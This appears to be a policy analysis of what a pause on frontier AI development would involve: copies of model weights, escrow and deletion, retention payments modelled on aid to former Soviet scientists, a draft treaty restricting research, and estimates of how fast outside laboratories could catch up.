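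At that rate, a developer using a two-year-old method needs 6 × 6 = 36 times as much computing power as a developer using the newest one. The yearly factor of six is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families range from 1 to 50, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six.

Small organisations may lose much less by being out of date. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time to see how much each had contributed. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that help more as training runs grow. A 100-fold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year.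 The researchers had to extrapolate to large models from experiments on tiny ones.

| Yearly improvement | Extra compute after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (at most, at small scale, from Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 3.5 times |
| 2 times (low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 6 times (central estimate of Ho and colleagues) | 6 times | 36 times | 216 times |
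| 50 times (their highest estimate) | 50 times | 2,500 times | 125,000 times |

The calculation assumes that the holder of the snapshot learns nothing new. If developers elsewhere publish their methods, the holder can adopt them. Even if methods improve sixfold a year, a holder who stays six months behind the best published work needs only about 2.4 times as much computing power to match it, however old the original snapshot is. Chinese laboratories publish a good deal, so an American company that paused alone could keep its methods fairly current by reading their work. If outsiders kept their methods secret, the company might restart after two years with ten times as many chips as they had and still be behind until it caught up on methods.

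Copies made before a pause would also lose value more slowly if nobody were making progress. In ordinary times, a stolen frontier model loses much of its value within months because better ones appear. Under a worldwide pause that also covered research on methods, the best model on the first day might still be the best three years later. Thieves would therefore have more reason to steal weights while the pause was working.

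Old weights also keep whatever abilities they had. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon today, it will still be able to in 2036.

### Joining, cheating and resuming

During a pause, outsiders can do at least what their existing copies of datasets, code and model weights allow. A copy adds to the leakage rate only if it leaves because of the pause, for example when an angry employee takes model weights to a rival or publishes them. An outside laboratory that was a year behind could then catch up overnight, at least with that model.

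Keeping copies makes it less costly for a company to join a pause. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on data, code and a half-trained model, and expects a one-year pause to cost it $5 billion in delayed sales. If it had to destroy its work, and replacing the work cost as much as the original, joining would cost $15 billion. If it can keep copies, joining costs $5 billion. A company with copies also risks less by trusting its rivals, because it can restart quickly if they break the agreement. If a government demanded deletion, fewer companies or countries would probably be willing to join.

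Copies also help a group that cheats. If a pause interrupts a 100-day training run on day 80, a covert group with a tenth of the chips would need 1,000 days to repeat the run from the start, but only 200 days to finish it from a copy of the partly trained model. If inspectors usually take a year to find a hidden data centre, they would catch a group that started from scratch long before it finished, but a group with a copy would already be done.

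The copies kept by companies that obey the pause matter just as much. Suppose inspectors discover the group on day 150, when it has 50 days left. A compliant company with the full set of chips could finish the same run from its own copy in 20 days, before the group. If it had deleted everything, it would need 100 days and would finish after the group. Widespread copies therefore make cheating faster but less rewarding, though if the compliant companies did resume, the pause would be over.

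Arms-control specialists have long discussed a similar problem, nuclear latency, which is a country's ability to build a weapon quickly if it decides to. The 2015 agreement with Iran was meant to keep the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb at a year or more, up from two or three months. It limited centrifuges and uranium stocks, since nobody could limit what Iranian physicists knew. The AI equivalent would be to limit and monitor large clusters of chips.

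Some disarmament advocates see the ability to rebuild nuclear arsenals as a safeguard, because no former nuclear power would gain much by rebuilding first if the others could do the same. This idea is known as virtual deterrence. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes an objection from a paper by Ford: relearning weapons design after a long absence can be terribly hard, so a country might not be able to rebuild when it needed to. This is less of a problem for a company that has a complete copy of its data, code and weights, and staff who still train small models. The bigger worry in AI is that a laboratory that resumed second might find its rival already using a better model to develop the next one, whereas a country that rebuilt its bombs second would still have a deterrent.

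### Escrow, inventories and deletion

Participants could put their unfinished models in escrow. Each company would encrypt its latest training run, leave the file with a neutral body and split the key among, say, five parties, any three of whom could open it together. The company could get its work back, but its employees could not secretly resume the run from that file.

The escrow rules would have to set the release time carefully. In the example above, the honest company has 50 days to respond and needs 20 of them for training. If the keyholders took 60 days to agree, it would lose the race, and companies that foresaw this would keep a private copy. But if any company could get its file back within hours, escrow would hardly slow a restart. A paused company that kept selling its current model would also need that model's weights on its servers, so escrow would suit only its unreleased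 models.

Escrow can also help a company show, when the pause ends, that it resumed from the version it deposited and not from a secretly improved one. At the start of the pause, inspectors can record a hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the file later produces the same hash, nobody has changed it. The check cannot reveal a second copy elsewhere, and a search for files with the same hash would miss a copy in which even one weight had been altered.

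An inventory also cannot rule out hidden copies. When South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, inspectors could compare its production records with the enriched uranium that remained. A shortfall would have suggested that some uranium was being kept elsewhere. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so a company can account for every file on its list while an employee keeps another copy at home. An inventory would still help honest companies find forgotten copies on old servers and at suppliers, where thieves might look first.

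Proving deletion is harder still. A company can show an inspector that it has crushed a disk. Computer scientists have also devised ways to prove that a device no longer holds a file. The inspector fills the device's whole memory with random data and asks for all of it back, which the device cannot provide if it has kept anything else. Both methods work only for devices the inspector knows about, and a frontier model fits on a pocket-sized disk. Signed promises are even weaker evidence. Facebook obtained certificates that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had deleted data about its users, but in 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed.

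Deleting copies can still help prevent theft, because it leaves fewer to guard. But a treaty that treated deletion as proof that nobody could restart development would give false assurance. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes irreversible disarmament as the unmaking of a whole system, including its materials, institutions and skills. To do the same for frontier AI, governments would have to scrap chips and disperse research teams as well as destroy files, and few companies would join a temporary pause that required this.

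## Measures to keep researchers from moving, and what they cost

A paused company can make staying more attractive, and a government can pay researchers to stay or ban the work wherever they might go. The mildest measures need no law, and a company can prepare them before a pause begins.

### What a company can offer

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* recommends warning staff when a pause looks likely within the next year. A company could estimate the odds with an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on whether a pause will happen. Early notice would give each employee time to prepare for a planned "pause role", so fewer people would be idle on the first day. But it would also give rivals more time to recruit staff, and discontented employees more time to copy files. If the company were about to list its shares, the prediction market's odds would also be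 valuable inside information.

Reassigning researchers to safety work costs little extra, because the company already pays their salaries. One commenter on the post says the company might also be able to end the pause sooner if everyone worked on safety, but admits that safety and capabilities are hard to separate, since many safety methods also make models more useful. Outsiders might therefore reasonably suspect that a company that had moved a thousand researchers to safety work had not really paused.

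For people who don't want other work, the post suggests paid leave, for several years if necessary. Unlike the non-competes that Google DeepMind has used in Britain, paid leave wouldn't stop a researcher in California from resigning and joining a rival the next day, so it keeps her only if she loses something by resigning. It also separates her from her colleagues, who may be one of her reasons for staying.

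Besides paying staff mainly in cash, a company could buy back the shares employees already hold, as one commenter on the post suggests. A buyback would protect employees from a fall in the share price, but they could take the money and leave. A cash bonus paid only when the pause ends would keep its value and still give them a reason to stay.

The bonus could be smaller than an outside offer and still keep a researcher, because moving is costly too. In the earlier illustration, a researcher who expects a three-year pause is $610,000 better off if she moves. A bonus worth slightly more than that today would keep her, whereas matching the outside offer would cost about $2.6 million. But the company can't tell who is about to leave, so it would have to offer the bonus to everyone, which would cost about $610 million for 1,000 researchers. If only 51 of them would otherwise have left, the company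 would spend about $12 million for each person it kept.

Ordinary pay is a larger expense. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, when the company's revenue was about $13 billion. Suppose a company of that size kept 1,000 researchers through a pause and paid them entirely in cash:

| Pay per researcher | Yearly cost for 1,000 | Share of $13 billion revenue |
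|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 billion | 8% |
| $2 million | $2 billion | 15% |
| $5 million | $5 billion | 38% |

Leading companies' revenues have grown since 2025, so these shares are probably too high for late 2026. Much of the cost is also not new, since the company was already paying these people, partly in stock. A halt would also save computing power. Cutting a fifth of OpenAI's $19 billion research computing budget for 2026 would save $3.8 billion, nearly twice the $2 billion pay bill, if its contracts allowed it.

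The cost would rise sharply if rivals were free to bid for researchers. Matt Deitke's package from Meta was worth about $62.5 million a year. Matching that for 50 people would add more than $3 billion a year.

One reply to the post argues that a company would not keep paying its researchers during a pause, because it would lose its lead and each new advance will probably cost more than the last. The reply calls spending billions to keep researchers from advancing AI "risky and ultimately defeatist". If customers left for newer models and the company's revenue fell by 40% a year, the $2 billion pay bill would grow from 15% of revenue to 26% after one year and 43% after two. This is a strong objection to a long pause by a single company. If all the leading companies paused, they would keep their customers and could probably afford to pay their researchers for years. They would also have less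 need to pay researchers to stay, because no domestic rival could offer frontier work.

### Payments to former Soviet scientists

Governments have paid scientists to stay before. Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and Western governments feared that weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* recounts that Igor Domaradskij, a senior Soviet germ-weapons scientist, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 because he was desperate for work.

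The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which began work in 1994. It funded civilian research by teams that included weapons scientists. By the end of 2007 it had committed $785.2 million to 2,578 projects with 69,218 participants, or about $11,300 per participant (Gerber and Ball, 2008, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*).

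To find out whether such grants worked, the US State Department paid for a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. Interviewers visited 20 institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) reported that a fifth of the scientists would consider working in a "rogue" state. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of a lecture by Ball, reports that 12% of scientists with Western grants were willing to move to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25% of the others. It adds that scientists with Western grants were less willing to move than those with only Russian grants, and that those who had done weapons research were no more or less willing than their colleagues.

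The survey measured what scientists said they would consider, and presumably few of them had received an offer from North Korea. It also excluded the closed weapons institutes and people who had already left. Interviewers had to replace 130 of the scientists originally chosen because those scientists were working abroad or in a distant part of Russia. Scientists who won Western grants may have had better prospects at home even without them, which would make the grants look more effective than they were.

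Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, avoided this last problem by comparing scientists who narrowly qualified for a grant with scientists who narrowly missed it. The grants came from a foundation set up by the financier George Soros, which in 1993 gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 scientists with at least three papers in recognised journals since 1988. Some scientists missed out because, for example, one of their papers had appeared in 1987. The two groups had similar careers before the grants, so later differences were probably due to the money.

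For scientists near the cut-off, a grant raised the chance of still publishing in 1998–2002 from 50% to 90% and more than doubled the number of papers they published. It had no significant effect on emigration overall. In Moscow, where scientists had more alternatives, the grant did not make them more likely to stay in science, but among those who stayed, it reduced emigration by 32 percentage points. A second grant, $1,000 for the teams of the highest-ranked scientists, seems to have made emigration easier, probably because it kept the team leaders productive and so employable abroad.

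According to Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by 2000, but tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. US-funded projects employed about 6,500 of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists that year (9% to 22%), according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Most of the others evidently did not sell secrets either, so it is hard to say how much difference this funding made.

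The programmes also paid many of the wrong people. The US Energy Department said its separate scheme had engaged more than 16,770 scientists. GAO examined 97 of the scheme's projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists involved did not claim any weapons experience. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reported that the department's nuclear security agency accepted that it needed better records but disputed the overall conclusion. More seriously, some of the institutes that received American money also supplied technology and expertise for Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr, and some lawmakers objected, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*.

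Grants did not always cover all of a scientist's time, so some recipients may have continued weapons work for the rest of the week. A scheme that keeps nearly all scientists in their home country can still fail. A 1996 report from the National Academies warned that one or two people like the spy Klaus Fuchs could do damage, and that information could leave without anyone emigrating.

#### What carries over to AI researchers

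Small grants worked in Russia because scientists there were very poor, some earning as little as $7 a month. A year's pay for an AI researcher might be $2 million. At that rate, everything the ISTC committed in its first fourteen years would pay 1,000 AI researchers for less than five months.

AI researchers also have better alternatives, so San Francisco is more like Moscow than a provincial Russian city. By analogy, money alone might not keep them in research but could still discourage some from going abroad. The team grants suggest a different risk. A researcher who publishes good safety work during a pause will remain attractive to foreign laboratories, so a scheme that keeps her skills fresh may also help her leave later.

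Choosing whom to pay would matter even more than it did in Russia. The leading AI companies have perhaps 5,000 researchers and engineers, so paying all of them $2 million a year would cost $10 billion. Paying only the 300 most important would cost $600 million, but the government would need the companies' help to identify them, and each company would have a reason to name all its staff so that the government would pay them. Voters might also object to the payments because the recipients are already millionaires and would not be doing their jobs.

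A public scheme would have to last as long as the pause. George Soros cut back his International Science Foundation after about three years. Gwynne reports in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that Soros had meant it as a stopgap, but other donors had not followed with permanent grants.

### A treaty that restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wants a worldwide halt that could last for decades, to prevent superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental work) until someone knows how to make it safe. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list questions that governments would have to answer first. They note that most plans rely on controlling chips and securing models, and ask whether human experts are another point of control. One suggestion is to change immigration law so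 that experts come to participating countries and stay. The United States could, for example, let foreign researchers at paused companies remain without an employer until the pause ended. That would cost almost nothing and remove the visa deadlines that might otherwise push them abroad.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, goes much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, tracked AI chips and restricted research itself. The restrictions would cover:

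- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- ways to train models across scattered sites, outside monitored data centres;
- better AI chips, and better ways to make them.

An international body would class each kind of restricted research as "controlled", which researchers could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited", which they would have to stop. Governments would also have to prevent people from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited work, such as research on certain training methods. Researchers could still build systems that read medical scans or drive cars.

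Scher and colleagues argue that a limit on training runs would fail without these rules. If methods improve threefold a year, as they estimate, a developer would need only about an eightieth as much computing power for the same result after four years. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller groups of chips and eventually monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

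The ban on assistance would close the remote-work route that Belrose predicted. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. If all three countries had joined, each government would have to stop its part of the arrangement.

#### How inspectors would check

Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, told them what the rules covered and punished violations. It would also take confidential reports from people who accidentally discovered something forbidden. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, with the researcher's own government watching for misconduct. Officials could track where these researchers worked and place auditors inside former AI companies. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs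 used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method might be a sign of secret research.

This looks manageable for the leading companies. A few hundred officials could interview 5,000 people twice a year. Job records would also help, since a well-known engineer who resigned and named no new employer would be easy to notice. It becomes much harder beyond the frontier companies. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, and think millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without attracting attention.

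The draft treaty relies on insiders to report some of what inspectors would miss. Governments would have to protect whistleblowers and their families and offer them asylum, and a secrecy agreement could not stop anyone from reporting a violation. A country could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory, though a refusal would alarm the other.

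### Objections to restricting people and research

The draft's limits on teaching and publishing would conflict with scientists' usual freedom to choose and share their work, and Americans would probably challenge them in court. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a ban was constitutional. The international body could also redraw the limits as AI changed, so a careful student might avoid a permitted topic in case it was banned halfway through her doctorate.

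Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the limits could be narrow outside AI, though perhaps "somewhat broad within AI", and that governments already restrict publication about nuclear weapons. The nuclear example helps show that such limits can be justified, but it is weaker evidence that they would work for AI. Nuclear secrecy began inside government laboratories, whereas thousands of people in private companies and universities already know how to improve AI models.

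Another objection to limiting researchers' movement is that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, with exceptions for reasons such as national security. The United States has ratified the covenant, while China has only signed it. The draft treaty's articles on research do not forbid emigration, but a government that found researchers leaving might add an exit ban of the kind China already uses. One commenter on the incentives post expects governments to nationalise the laboratories and make it illegal for AI researchers to emigrate or work for anyone else, though to compete in an AI race rather than to enforce a pause. Scientists may accept some limits when the danger is clear. In the Russian survey, most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

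#### An indefinite pause and the power to enforce it

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett at MIRI), who later co-founded Mechanize, which makes AI training environments, argued in 2023 that a temporary pause could easily become permanent. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He gave the example of Germany, where a moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident was meant to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. He thought an AI pause would be renewed by default because nobody knew how to prove that a new system was safe.

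Like Belrose, he feared the power that enforcing a long pause would require. He cited cheaper chips and an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for image recognition about every nine months, a rate that would reduce it about 10,000-fold in ten years. Since people can find better methods in small experiments, he thought that preventing such discoveries would require worldwide monitoring and police action against what is ordinarily free speech. In his view, a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, and the damage to institutions might outlast it. He accepted that even this would be better than an imminent AI catastrophe, but first wanted strong evidence that one was coming.

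MIRI's researchers agree with Matthew Barnett that a limit on training runs cannot hold while methods keep improving. They would stop the improvement early, while perhaps a few thousand people can contribute to it. Barnett's objection applies later, if the knowledge spreads or a small group makes a breakthrough. The draft therefore looks much easier to enforce without a police state for five years than for fifty.

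Scher and colleagues respond to the worry about tyranny by saying that the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Their proposal would limit the inspectors' power by sharing control among countries, defining that power narrowly and making its use transparent. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is distant or unlikely would be accepting real surveillance now to prevent a speculative concentration of power.

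Their answer on whether the restrictions would be permanent is weaker. They suggest lifting the restrictions once safety researchers have shown years of success and experts agree that the methods work, but they leave the details open. Without a clearer test, opponents of AI could always ask for more evidence. But pauses do sometimes end, as the American halt on dangerous virus experiments did after three years.

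#### Leaving before the rules take effect

Harsh rules could drive out the researchers they are meant to keep. In the earlier illustration, a researcher who did not know how long a pause would last did best to wait six months and find out, because she could still leave later. If the government announced that it would close the border in six months, she would lose that option. Moving at once would be worth $0.24 million on average, which would be better than staying.

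About 17,000 East Germans a month left for the West in the first half of 1961, and about 30,000 left in July, as fears grew that the government would seal the border. It began building the Berlin Wall on 13 August. Most AI researchers have far less reason to flee, but if they expected restrictions on moving, they would have a similar incentive to leave while they still could.

A government can avoid a rush to leave by acting without warning, but companies would then lose the early notice that helps them find new work for their staff. A treaty would also take a long time to negotiate, mostly in public. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency, which would give opponents years of warning before the stricter rules.

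Researchers would gain less by leaving early if both the United States and China had joined the pause, because the remaining countries have far fewer chips. They would also have less reason to hurry if the rules restricted the work but not their travel. If the government announced retention payments before the restrictions and paid them only at the end of the pause, anyone who left early would lose the money.

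## How much displaced people, data and copies would change the outcome

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote that a Western pause on large training runs could drive AI development into laxer jurisdictions. A reader said Silicon Valley was already close to the laxest place on Earth for technology, and asked which jurisdictions were ready to take in the people and chips. Christiano replied that if the West paused, anyone who did not pause would be much laxer.

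He still expected a US-only pause to slow AI materially, because people and hardware do not move freely. He was less sure how much of the delay would last. He expected AI progress to return substantially towards its old path over the long term, but left open whether catch-up would undo 10%, 50% or 90% of the delay. The lasting delay from a one-year pause would then be almost eleven months, six months or about five weeks.

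Some of that catching up would happen without displacement. Christiano was discussing a pause that did not restrict chip production, so the paused companies could keep buying chips and use them all when they resumed. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. A company whose stock grew at that rate would end a one-year pause with two and a half times the computing power it had at the start. Displacement would add to this only by making outsiders faster, and how much faster depends on how much an extra researcher would help a laboratory with no additional chips.

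### More researchers, the same chips

Economists often describe research with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one, with equal weights on people and compute, is

*research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × people^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

Compute, people and output all start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily people can replace compute. When σ is near zero, adding people without adding compute barely raises output, just as a haulage firm with ten lorries gains almost nothing from an eleventh driver. When σ is exactly 1, output is the square root of the product of compute and people, so doubling the staff makes up for losing half the chips. The table shows how much output rises when only the staff grows.

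| Elasticity (σ) | 10% more staff | Twice the staff | Five times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 38% | 95% |
| 1 | 5% | 41% | 124% |
| 2.58 | 5% | 47% | 171% |

The elasticity matters a great deal if staff numbers rise fivefold, but hardly at all if they rise by 10%. Displacement would probably be closer to the 10% rise, at least for a large outside laboratory. Such a laboratory would need 41% to 50% more researchers to become 20% faster by hiring alone, at any elasticity from 0.5 to 2.58. At an elasticity of 0.1, no amount of hiring would raise output by more than about 8%.

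The assumption of equal weights matters more. It fits a company that spends about as much on researchers as on computing power for research. This was roughly true of OpenAI in 2024, when it reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, but spending on compute has since grown much faster. If researchers now cost a quarter as much as the chips they use, 10% more staff adds about 2% to output. A laboratory that is short of chips also gains less from extra staff. If it had four times as many researchers per chip as in the balanced case, and the elasticity were 0.5, 10% more staff would also add about 2%.

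Even these figures may be too high, because research output can grow faster than progress. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as much, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing.

#### Why the estimates disagree

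*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then looked at how each company's mix of compute and people changed as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. A strong shift towards compute would mean that it is a good substitute for researchers. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

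Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

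The two versions give different results because chips became cheaper while frontier models grew. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages and the largest training run grows tenfold. A unit of compute then costs half as much, but a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. A company that shifts its budget from people to chips therefore appears to be buying more of something that has become cheaper in the first version, and paying more for something it cannot do without in the second.

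The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They consider this their coarsest variable, and it could badly distort the second estimate. Their staff counts also include people who do no research.

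Others have borrowed or assumed a value for the elasticity. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument from Epoch AI that uses 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes a value of 1 and then tests others. Manufacturing is a poor guide to research, though, and an elasticity near zero is hard to reconcile with the field's history if raw compute is the input. Since 2012 the computing power available for AI experiments has grown about a hundred-million-fold, and the research workforce at the frontier perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If the two worked only in fixed proportions, increases in one of them would have been nearly useless for much of that time.

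A pause would make the second version less of an obstacle for outsiders, because the experiments they need to reach the frontier would stop getting bigger while the frontier stood still. Each new chip would then let them run more of those experiments. They would face the full problem again only once they had caught up.

### Who controls the chips

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of March 2025, about 75% of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15% was in China. Companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the dataset, up from 40% in 2019. The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power, and it may miss more in China than elsewhere because of secrecy. But the American share is large enough that an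 American pause would probably stop AI training on most of the chips suited to it.

Chinese laboratories have partly made up for this by renting Nvidia chips abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

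If each release is as big a step forward as before, doubling the time between releases halves the rate of progress. The slowdown might be smaller if Moonshot put more into each release. The company also has reason to stress the damage if it hopes for looser rules, and to play it down to investors, so its forecast is only a rough guide.

The production function shows how hard it would be to make up for such a loss by recruiting. Suppose an outside laboratory loses half its computing power. To get back to its old output, it needs twice as many researchers at an elasticity of 1 and 2.7 times as many at 0.7, while at 0.5 no number is enough. Supporters of a national pause can therefore reasonably care more about chip controls than about defectors, provided the controls work. Smuggling, domestic Chinese chips and data centres under false ownership would weaken them.

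An American pause could also undermine the controls if the law stopped American companies from training but let them rent their idle chips to anyone still allowed to train. A laboratory in Europe or the Gulf could then train a frontier model in a Texas data centre, and outsiders would gain far more from this than from a few dozen recruits.

### When AI does much of the research

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which changes what a laboratory gains when a person joins. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much its researchers rely on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In October 2026, the agents finished 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose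 from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that serves models to users. OpenAI also asked 101 people how many colleagues they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of the team. The trade was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that a researcher who leaves such a company loses access to agents worth several colleagues.

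A new employer that is short of chips would struggle to replace the AI agents that a researcher used in their old job. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The new employer would have to take the computing power for this from its experiments.

The quality of the AI agents also matters. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9%. Epoch AI finds that the best models gain about 14 points a year. A laboratory whose models are eight months behind is therefore about nine points behind, and its researchers would be less than half as productive as those at the frontier. A researcher who defected to it would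 lose as much productivity unless she could keep using the frontier models. American companies might still sell her access if she moved to Paris, but they would try to refuse it if she moved to Beijing.

Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that much of the leaders' advantage now comes from AI assistance. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at the company and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls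 to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

However, one detail of METR's work suggests that a single person can still take a lot of valuable knowledge to another organisation. Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic may have been overcautious, but it evidently believes that a few pages of facts would help a rival, and many of its senior researchers must know those facts by heart.

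#### From scarce judgement to full automation

Whitfill and Wu model a future in which AI can fully replace human researchers by counting both as labour:

*research labour = people + (quality of methods × compute for running AI) ÷ compute needed per AI researcher*

Suppose 100 defectors join a laboratory with 1,000 researchers. If the laboratory's AI does no research, its research labour rises by 10%. If the AI does as much research as another 1,000 people, the rise is 5%, and if it does as much as 99,000 people, the rise is 0.1%. In that last case, chips would supply most of the research labour as well as run the experiments.

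Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The companies now employ thousands. At that point, a resignation would do little to weaken a pause, but a stolen copy of the model would be a much greater threat because anyone with the copy and enough chips would have the workforce too.

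Before then, some people may become more valuable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, some of which only humans can do. If AI does nine days of a ten-day project almost instantly, the project still takes about a day, and a second person who can do that day's work doubles the laboratory's output. In late 2026 the remaining work seems to be largely judging which ideas are worth trying. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement, and credited people with the ideas they discussed from the company's GPT-6 Astra model. But they said the company's coding agent had helped to generate important insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge would last.

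If a pause began in 2027, the departure of a few dozen people with unusually good judgement would matter more than you would expect from their number. The departure of ordinary engineers would matter less than it would have in 2023, because agents can increasingly do their work wherever agents and chips are available.

### How soon outsiders would catch up

A simple calculation brings speed, chips and know-how together. Measure the gap in months of progress at the frontier's normal pace. If the frontier is frozen, then

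*months to catch up = (gap − head start) ÷ (outsiders' own speed × speed-up)*

The head start is the progress an outsider gains at once from a defector or a copied file. Outsiders' own speed is 1 if they normally advance as fast as the frontier. At a speed of 1 and with no displacement, an outsider eight months behind catches up in eight months. If displacement makes it 20% faster, it needs 8 ÷ 1.2, or about 6.7 months. The cases below assume no head start, and the figures in the first two columns are illustrative.

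| Who pauses, and who is catching up | Gap and own speed | No displacement | 20% faster | 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company; a close rival | 2 months, full speed | 2 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One company; a weaker rival | 4 months, full speed | 4 months | 3.3 | 2.7 |
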